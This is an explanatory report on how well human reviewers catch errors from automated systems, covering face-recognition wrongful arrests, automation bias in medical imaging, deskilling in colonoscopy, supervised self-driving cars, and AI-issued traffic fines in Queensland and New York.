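Suppose the reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces the total number of errors as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than 5.6% of the correct outputs. If the machine is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to 0.5%, so the reviewer has to be more careful when the machine is more accurate.

This sum treats all errors as equally harmful. In a criminal search, a false match usually does more harm than a missed match, so the police can sensibly tolerate many missed matches to prevent one false match.

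### Seeing that a face match is wrong

The average person gets 10% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. Specialists do better, but they find it harder to choose from a list of candidates than to judge a single pair. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* gives scores on both tasks for forensic examiners, students and seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces.

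| | Pairs of photos | Candidate lists |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 97% | 76% |
| Forensic examiners | 90% | 69% |
| Students | 82% | 46% |

Work experience alone does not make reviewers better at identifying faces. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* reports that Australian passport officers, who check candidate lists as part of their job, did no better on average than university students.

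A more accurate algorithm can make the examiner's task harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer face matchers. The newer software returned closer look-alikes. Examiners using its lists chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when the person was absent.

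The better algorithm may still find more culprits overall. Suppose the old algorithm lists the right person in 80% of searches and the examiner picks that person in 75% of those, for a success rate of 60%. If the new algorithm lists the right person in 98% of searches and the examiner picks that person in 68% of those, the rate rises to about 67%. But when the culprit is not in the gallery, the better algorithm only makes a false match more likely, because the look-alikes it lists are closer.

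Longer lists also led to more false matches and fewer correct ones in experiments by Heyer and colleagues, which used lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. The Michigan State Police examiner in one wrongful arrest case worked from a list of 243.

Poor images can make a reviewer's check useless. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues showed 100 untrained people 320 pairs of photos, each with one sharp face and one at low resolution. They chose pairs that were difficult for an algorithm, to imitate a candidate list. When the low-resolution face had only 10 pixels between the eyes, people were right 50.7% of the time, but their average certainty was 77%. The face recognition model ArcFace was right on 95.3% of the same pairs. At 5 pixels, people did better than ArcFace, but both were wrong more often than right. Trained examiners might do better at 10 pixels, but an untrained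 officer with such an image could neither confirm nor refute the match, and might not realise it.

### Information that the machine lacks

A reviewer who looks at the same two photos as the software has little extra information, apart from details such as moles that the software loses when it shrinks the image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the software errs on challenging cases, which people may also be unable to resolve. A detective who checks where the suspect was at the time of the crime has a different kind of evidence, as does a doctor who knows the patient's history.

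Sometimes the person reviewing an AI's output also supplied its input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and then saw an AI's assessment. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The operators' advice on whether to take a biopsy was right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards. Five patients are too few for a general conclusion, but an operator who chooses a misleading view may mislead both the AI and the person checking it.

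### Time, effort and the supervising driver

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer with a long queue of cases has the same incentive to save effort by accepting the AI's output.

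A driver who supervises an automated car has the least time to catch an error. A radiologist can look at a scan again, but a driver may have to notice and correct an error within a few seconds, after months without one. If a car averages 30 miles per hour and makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles, someone who drives for an hour a day will have to step in about once a month. If the car makes such errors a tenth as often, that becomes about once every 11 months.

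If drivers become less attentive as the car improves, they cancel part of the improvement. Suppose one car makes an error every 1,000 miles and its driver fails to correct 10% of its errors, while a better car makes an error every 10,000 miles and its driver fails to correct 50%. The better car makes a tenth as many errors, but uncorrected errors fall only by half, from one per 10,000 miles to one per 20,000. Uncorrected errors could even increase if drivers who had missed very few errors began to miss nearly all of them.

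Those percentages are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. The safety report notes that people who monitor automated systems, for example in aviation, overlook problems the system does not flag. The supervising driver in the Tempe crash had the authority to brake, but was watching a television show on a route the test cars had driven many times. A single case cannot show how common such inattention is.

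The driver's task also differs from reviewing a scan because there is often no output to check. If the software fails to detect a lorry, the driver has to notice the lorry and realise that the car is not slowing down, which may not be clear until it is too late to stop.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

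People can follow wrong advice without being biased. If a doctor is right 80% of the time and the software 95%, the doctor should usually accept the software's answer when the two disagree, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. The clearest sign of automation bias is that someone who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer after seeing the software's wrong answer. Loss of skill is a separate problem because it affects people's work without the software. A doctor can trust the software too much and still read scans well alone.

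In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how much wrong advice affects radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. All ten suggestions in a practice round were right, but in the main round the suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiology society that published the study.

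| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is large, but the experiment does not show how much harm an AI would do in a clinic. It compared wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so some of the effect may come from right suggestions that helped. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time. At that rate, inexperienced readers would grade about 62% of mammograms correctly. If the suggestions were wrong 5% of the time and readers trusted them as much, they would grade about 77% correctly. Whether the AI helps these readers depends on how many mammograms they would grade correctly without it.

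Some of the effect may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate regardless of the label.

In later experiments, experience also helped reviewers catch AI errors, but the size of the benefit varied. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a weak spot that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as normal, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

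People can also recognise the right answer and still not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists with wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had graded the image correctly, they followed the AI and changed their plan for the patient.

### Counting corrections as well as mistakes

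AI advice can correct people's errors as well as cause new ones, so a fair test counts both. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images with help from a working AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

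With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. One kind of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often an estimate fell on the wrong side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 readings with the AI, the experts followed it in moving their estimate across the threshold. This corrected 29 wrong answers but made 38 right ones wrong, so the AI slightly worsened these decisions even though it improved the average estimate.

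Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study could not measure because no group judged the images twice without the AI. There were 19 reversals with time pressure and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight. The experts' overall level of trust may therefore have been reasonable, but they needed a way to tell which of the AI's estimates were bad.

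### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

If reviewers lose skill through relying on a machine, they will also become worse at catching its errors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a loss at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

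The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

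Other changes at the clinics could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have examined each patient more quickly, but the researchers had no data on examination times. The clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with the AI on. Loss of skill could have lowered the rates both with and without AI, but so could a change in workload or patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

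A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
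| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors had a statistically significant improvement while using the AI. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

Both results could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may have been temporary. Doctors may pay less attention on days without the AI they have come to expect, then recover once they stop using it permanently. Learning with AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025)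 found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six people.

### When two judgments are better than one

Human review works best when people and machines make different mistakes. In 2018 NIST and several universities tested 184 people, 87 of them trained professionals, on difficult pairs of faces. Combining one examiner's answers with the best algorithm's gave a perfect score, better than either alone (Route Fifty, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). Combining several examiners' answers also made accuracy higher and more consistent (Medical Xpress, 2018).

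For example, suppose the examiner and the algorithm each rate a pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). If the examiner leans slightly towards a match and gives +1, and the algorithm gives −3, the average is −1, so the combined answer is "different". The more confident judgment decides the answer, which helps if more confident judgments are more often right. Neither judgment influences the other, because they are averaged only after both are complete.

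The test had only 20 pairs, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to about 14% on similar pairs. Algorithms have also improved greatly since 2018, so giving a much weaker human judgment equal weight could now do harm. In police procedures, the examiner usually sees the algorithm's candidates first, and Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police forces combine independent judgments.

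In colonoscopy, doctors see the software's suggestions immediately, yet the combination has worked well in trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in a trial of 1,058. This is probably partly because checking a marked spot is much easier than searching the whole bowel. The software can mark a polyp that the doctor overlooked, and the doctor can quickly dismiss a bubble or fold that the software marked by mistake. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer. A Swedish trial of breast screening also found more cancers with AI support.

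A person working with a strong model can also do worse than the model alone. In a trial with written case descriptions, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

### Designs for better review

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer has reduced over-reliance in experiments, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This approach takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task instead of only approving a result. Explanations of the machine's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone.

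The evidence is mixed on whether warning people about AI errors helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings helped non-experts in a simulated medical task. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that doctors reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Dratsch suggested showing the AI's confidence and making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions, but his mammography experiment tested neither measure.

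For face matching, the choice of reviewer matters as much as the procedure. Students and forensic examiners differed by 23 percentage points on candidate lists, so an agency could improve its results a lot by testing its staff and giving the work to those who do it well. Shorter lists would also help, though cutting them too far will remove some of the right candidates.

Any organisation can measure its human review by recording the reviewer's first answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. Once the correct answer is known, the organisation can count how many errors the machine helped to correct and how many the machine introduced. For police face searches, investigators would also have to record whether each candidate later proved to be the right person, but British forces do not always record even the search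 itself.

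## From a false face match to an arrest

Several people usually have a chance to stop a false face match before it leads to an arrest. An analyst runs the search, a detective follows up the result, a witness may look at photos, and in the United States a judge often has to sign a warrant. None of them stopped the error in the case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida.

The most detailed account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, filed in July in Dillon's lawsuit against the police. It gives Dillon's case rather than a court's findings, and his lawyers present some of its claims as beliefs they cannot yet prove.

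### A photograph of a screen

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning a police officer watched the security footage and took two photos of the screen with his phone. According to the complaint, the man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

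A copy of the video file would have given a better image. The restaurant's manager told the detective, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly. Dillon's lawyers believe the man had ordered through an app, in which case payment records could have identified him without face recognition. They also believe the police looked for neither the older footage nor the payment records.

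O'Connell searched booking photos and the county's sex offender register, found nobody, and sent the images to neighbouring agencies.

### "93% match"

James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the images through face recognition software. O'Connell's notes of 15 December record the result as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The figure was a similarity score, so it did not mean that Dillon was 93% likely to be the man.

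The software was FACES, which police across Florida share, according to CBS News. It held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that it runs algorithms from Idemia. Another Idemia algorithm did very well in the British laboratory tests. But a good algorithm does not prevent this kind of error, because a search of millions of faces will probably find somebody who looks very like the culprit even if the culprit is not in the gallery.

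Walters could have refused to search with such a poor image. Forensic guidance cited in the complaint recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and more than the minimum when conditions are not ideal. He could also have sent O'Connell the other candidates and their scores, with a warning that the result was only a lead. If ten other men had scored 92%, for example, the 93% would have looked much less impressive. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did none of this.

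O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls telling him that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. By Dillon's account, O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. With a clear image of the suspect, O'Connell could have checked for the scar. The complaint says that O'Connell left the call out of the case file.

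### The line-up

In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photos, one of Dillon and five of "fillers", people known to be innocent. She chose Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had seen the man several times, so a detective could reasonably find this persuasive. But more than two months had passed, and the police never showed any photos to the girl, who had spoken to the man.

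The manager's choice was also not independent of the face match. Suppose the culprit is not in the database, and the software returns an innocent man because he looks like the culprit. The police then choose fillers who look like the innocent man, so the fillers will usually look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit well is therefore likely to pick the innocent man. The same resemblance misleads both the software and the witness, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears to be.

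Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each student learned a man's face by sorting eight photos into those that showed him and those that did not. The student then looked at six mugshots, one at a time, and could pick one or none. Each student did this for six different men.

In most of the line-ups, an innocent look-alike replaced the man. The look-alike was the person the ArcFace algorithm ranked as most similar to him in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Each man's line-ups used the same five fillers.

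| Gallery | Line-ups | Picked the look-alike | Picked a filler | Average for each filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | 208 | 8.2% | 32.2% | 6.4% | 59.6% |
| 5,000 images | 208 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 6.8% | 57.2% |
| About 24,000 images | 104 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 8.5% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller galleries, students picked the look-alike only slightly more often than the average filler, but they picked him more than twice as often with the largest.

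When the right man was in the line-up, students picked him 54.9% of the time. Comparing this with how often they picked the look-alike gives a rough measure of how strongly an identification suggests guilt. Students were 6.7 times as likely to pick the right man as an innocent look-alike for the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as likely for the largest. Suppose the evidence before a line-up gives a suspect a 10% chance of being the culprit. If the witness then picks him, that chance rises to 43% for the smallest gallery and 23% for the largest.

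Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make mistaken witnesses more confident, but the evidence for this is weaker. Students who picked somebody from a line-up without the right man rated their confidence at 5.8 out of 10 for the smallest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 6.2 for the largest. The difference between the smallest and the largest could easily be due to chance.

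The study is too small to give a precise rate for real line-ups. Students picked the look-alike from the largest gallery in 21 of 104 line-ups, so the true rate for similar line-ups could plausibly be from 14% to 29%. Only eight men served as culprits, and two of them did not appear in the line-ups for the largest gallery, so particular faces may explain part of the increase. All the photos were of Black men, and the results may differ for other groups. The students had also just studied several photos of the culprit, whereas a real witness may see a stranger briefly and look at a line-up weeks later.

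In other ways, the experiment may understate the problem. Police galleries can be more than a thousand times larger than the one in the experiment, so they may contain closer look-alikes. The researchers also chose fillers who resembled the culprit, while the complaint describes a practice of choosing fillers who resemble the suspect. That practice makes an innocent look-alike stand out more.

### The warrant

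While preparing the line-up, O'Connell asked for records from number-plate cameras in the county around Jacksonville Beach. The cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. Dillon could have travelled another way, but the lack of sightings was a good reason to check his phone or bank records. According to the ACLU complaint, O'Connell did no further work on the case for six months. He then applied for an arrest warrant on 31 July 2024.

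To arrest someone, American police need "probable cause," which means reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. A judge who decides from a written application depends on the police to include the evidence against their theory. The complaint compares what O'Connell knew with what he wrote.

| What the investigation had found | What the application said, according to the complaint |
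|---|---|
| The search used poor images of the suspect | A "93% match", with nothing about image quality |
| The manager was busy and did not hear all that the man said to the girl | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
| An officer showed the six photos one at a time, then all together | The line-up was "sequential" |
| The suspect was a regular customer, and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Nothing |
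| Dillon denied everything and described his scar | Nothing |
| The cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles | Nothing |

The warrant application also stated that the manager had picked the same man as the software, as if these were two separate pieces of evidence. A judge signed the warrant the next day.

On 26 August a deputy from Dillon's home county arrested him in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail, pledged his truck to get out and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. Biometric Update reports that Dillon had sent them text messages suggesting that he spent the day of the incident at work. O'Connell could have asked for those messages when he phoned Dillon ten months earlier.

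The Jacksonville Beach police have replied that they submit all warrant requests to the state attorney's office, and that whether to proceed is "solely their decision". The city does not comment on pending litigation, according to Orlando Weekly. If the complaint is right, those who approved the warrant did not have the evidence that pointed away from Dillon.

Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said he would "probably kick" an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs FACES, said it was wrong to find probable cause from a search result alone. Its sheriff was a defendant in the original lawsuit, ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), but not in the July version. Neither reply addresses the main difficulty, which is that O'Connell also had a confident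 witness.

### Detroit, Fargo and Milton Keynes

The case of Robert Williams shows that a person sometimes chooses the suspect from the software's results. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. The software had searched about 49 million images and ranked an old driving licence photo of him ninth among 243 candidates. An examiner then picked that photo from the list. A rule limiting police to the top candidate would have protected Williams, but it would also have excluded correct matches that the software ranked lower.

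Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent far longer in jail, partly because the warrant came from another state. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her in July 2025 over bank frauds in North Dakota. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records showing that she had been more than 1,200 miles from the crime, and she was released on Christmas Eve, by which time she had lost her home, car and dog.

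Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the match came from the photo on the fraudster's fake identity card, and that the detective did not disclose this. If a fake card shows somebody other than the person using it, even a correct match will lead to the wrong person. She also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the match too weak to support charges on its own.

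In January 2026, police in Southampton arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, after a search of the UK's Police National Database. His solicitor, Gould, describes the arrest in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. The database held Choudhury's photo only because police had wrongly arrested him more than four years before the burglary. He spent almost ten hours in custody before the officers who came to interview him saw that he was not the man in the suspect's picture. If this account is right, an officer could have prevented the arrest by visiting him with the picture first.

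Gould connects the arrest to the database software's higher false positive rate for Asian men. The higher rate may have contributed, but a single case is not enough to show that it did, because the software also produces false matches for people in other groups.

### The law on face matches as evidence

Many police forces already have a rule that a face match is only a lead. Under the Jacksonville Beach policy, search results are "strictly investigative leads" and officers are to rely on the agency's "own identity determination". The ACLU objects in its complaint that the policy does not explain what such a determination requires, so an officer could believe a line-up is enough. Under guidance for British police, matches are also only leads. Lipps alleges that Fargo had no policy.

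In November 2026 an American court considered Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a Kentucky detective who allegedly ignored such a rule when he had Osorio arrested. According to ID Tech, Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest, and saw "good reason" to believe that there would have been no warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

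The search had returned two different men, according to a newsletter's summary of the lawsuit (Uniting Now (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man*). One result was an old booking photo of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the other was somebody else's Facebook profile, so at least one of the matches had to be wrong.

The decision comes early in the case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the facts in the complaint are true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Meredith also refused, for now, to grant him qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

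It is also unclear whether a line-up based on a face match counts as corroboration. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in 2023 after a face match and after the victim picked her photo from a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not described the culprit as pregnant. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported her lawsuit against the detective, but she lost in 2025.

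An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. In Detroit, the settlement of Williams's lawsuit bars officers from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, according to the ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler.

Either rule would probably have stopped the case against Dillon. Indiana's applies earlier, before a look-alike's photo can influence the witness's memory. Detroit's still allows the line-up, which could be useful if the police later find independent evidence. Either rule could also stop a case against a guilty person, because a match and a victim who saw the attacker's face may sometimes be the only evidence. Indiana's rule would do little if a detective's judgment that the two photos look similar counted as other evidence, because the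 software already chose the photo for its similarity.

### Counting wrongful arrests

In June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face match. Its statement *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) lists police in ten states. Osorio is not among the 15, so the count is now at least 16. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up.

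These cases prove that the error keeps happening and show how, but they can't tell us how often, because many cases probably never become public. The ACLU complaint gives the dates of both the arrest and the first public report for 13 cases. The median time between the two was eight months, and the longest was almost five years. Many wrongful arrests from 2026 may therefore still be unknown.

Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma waited the longest, spending six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. Her case also shows how a search can be left out of the record, so that a defendant may never learn that software was involved. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank's investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told one county's police that the match came from face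 recognition, but not who had run the search. He told police in two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her.

Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another man, whom she calls "Nick", who was arrested in a Jacksonville investigation. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge his case. Expungement protects an innocent person by removing the case from the public record, but this also makes such cases harder to count.

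The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. At least six of the 16 people lived far from the crime, which made their innocence easier to prove. Someone who lives nearby and was home alone may be unable to show that the match was false, and may even plead guilty. The count also leaves out disputed cases. For example, Jacksonville officers arrested Willie Lynch in 2015 after a FACES search, and he maintained that the match was wrong.

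Estimates of how many people have been wrongly arrested after a false match could differ greatly. Police in Reno arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system flagged him. He alleges that the city's officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Even if that is true, some of those arrests may have been of the right person and unlawful only because the police had too little evidence.

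Police defend face recognition by pointing to the crimes it helps to solve. The Metropolitan Police, for example, made 962 arrests after live alerts in 2024–25. This is strong evidence that the technology finds wanted people. But the figure cannot be compared directly with the American count, because police use live cameras to find people already on a watchlist, while Dillon's case began with an unknown man in a poor image. An arrest also does not mean that a crime has been solved, since Dillon's would have looked like a success for 59 days.

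A fair comparison requires the number of arrests that follow face matches and the share that are wrong. Suppose American police had made 20,000 such arrests. The 16 known errors would then amount to one in 1,250 arrests. If only one error in 20 became public, there would have been 320 errors, or about one in 60 arrests. The count of solved cases also needs adjusting, because some of those crimes would have been solved without face recognition.

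Better records would narrow this range. In its model policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells agencies to keep records of all face recognition examinations, in line with the rules on evidence that could help a defendant. To calculate an error rate, agencies would also have to record whether each search led to an arrest and how the case ended.

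## Fines, alarms and refusals issued at scale

A detective who wants to arrest someone over a face match usually has days or weeks to check it. A clerk who approves camera fines may have seconds per photo, and a school that receives a gun alert has a minute or two. When reviewers are this rushed, the person affected often has to notice the error and get it reversed.

### From false flags to wrong fines

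Suppose a traffic camera looks for drivers holding phones and wrongly flags 0.1% of ten million passing cars. That makes 10,000 false flags. Reviewers reject a share c of them, and the rest become fines. A share a of the wrongly fined drivers appeal, and a share w of those win. The number of wrong fines that stand is

10,000 × (1 − c) × (1 − a × w)

The table assumes that 80% of these appeals succeed.

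| False flags that reviewers reject | Wrong fines issued | Still standing if 5% appeal | Still standing if 30% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 9,600 | 7,600 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,800 | 3,800 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 960 | 760 |
| 99% | 100 | 96 | 76 |

Better review helps much more than extra appeals. If reviewers rejected 90% of false flags instead of half, they would prevent 4,000 wrong fines. A sixfold rise in appeals would increase the number of wrong fines cancelled by only 1,000.

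### Camera fines in Queensland

Cameras in Queensland, Australia, photograph the front seats of passing cars, and software looks for phones and badly worn seatbelts. It made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). The software ruled out 98.7% of them. Staff at the camera vendor reviewed the remaining 2.7 million, and the state's revenue office then checked the possible offences. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports that 114,000 fines resulted.

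Reviewers therefore rejected roughly 96% of the flags, so they were clearly not approving everything the software sent them. But with about 2.6 million wrong flags, even a low rate of missed errors would produce many wrong fines. If the two checks together let through 0.1% of the wrong flags, 2,600 fines would be wrong, or about 2% of the total. If they let through 1%, 26,000 would be wrong, or nearly a quarter.

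The published figures do not show which is closer. In February 2025 a member of the state parliament asked the transport minister for the software's error rates and the share of fines that drivers contested successfully. The reply, in Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), gave no figures and referred the matter to the Treasurer. Missed offences are even harder to count because, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*, the system deletes images in which the software finds no offence.

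Some photos are also hard for anyone to judge. The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties says in its *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* that bright light often washes out the passenger's side, which can hide a belt. Nearly 75% of the state's seatbelt fines are for wearing a belt incorrectly, which is harder to see than a missing belt.

A penalty can be wrong even if the software and the reviewers read the photo correctly. Queensland doubles the penalty points for a driver's second seatbelt or phone offence within a year. Because of a design fault, the camera system wrongly gave double points to 1,842 drivers, according to Information Age, an Australian technology publication.

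### New York's bus cameras

New York's buses carry cameras that photograph cars blocking bus lanes and stops. OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025) reports that the system issued about 800 tickets because of a programming error by the vendor, Hayden AI, and another 3,000 during what should have been a 60-day warning period. The MTA, which runs the buses, said that the warning period normally exposes such glitches and that it was cancelling the tickets and refunding anyone who had paid.

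New York's traffic cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day. The city told NBC New York that a person reviews each one, but would not say how many reviewers it has or how they missed the faulty tickets. At 15 seconds per violation, the work would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. More time might not have helped reviewers catch the warning-period tickets, because a photo of a car in a bus lane does not show whether fines have started.

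A fault tied to one location can cause the same driver to be fined repeatedly. Under the scale in New York City's *MTA bus camera violations*, the fine rises from $50 for a first offence to $250 for a fifth within 12 months. Someone wrongly fined five times in that period for parking in the same legal space would owe $750 in total.

### Why appeals undercount errors

The rate of successful appeals can be far lower than the error rate, though operators sometimes cite it as evidence of accuracy. Suppose a camera system issues 100,000 correct fines and 1,000 wrong ones. If 5% of the wrongly fined drivers appeal and 80% of those win, there will be 40 successful appeals among 101,000 fines, or 0.04%. The true error rate is about 1%, 25 times as high.

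Many people have good reason to pay a fine they do not owe. An appeal with an 80% chance of cancelling a $50 fine is worth $40 on average. If it takes three hours, anyone who values their time at more than about $13 an hour is better off paying.

Some disputes also end without a ruling. According to an opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Queensland’s seatbelt fines deserve a Robodebt warning*, prosecutors in Queensland dropped cases at the last minute. The drivers could not claim their costs, and the court never heard their complaints about the cameras. A count of court defeats would leave these cases out.

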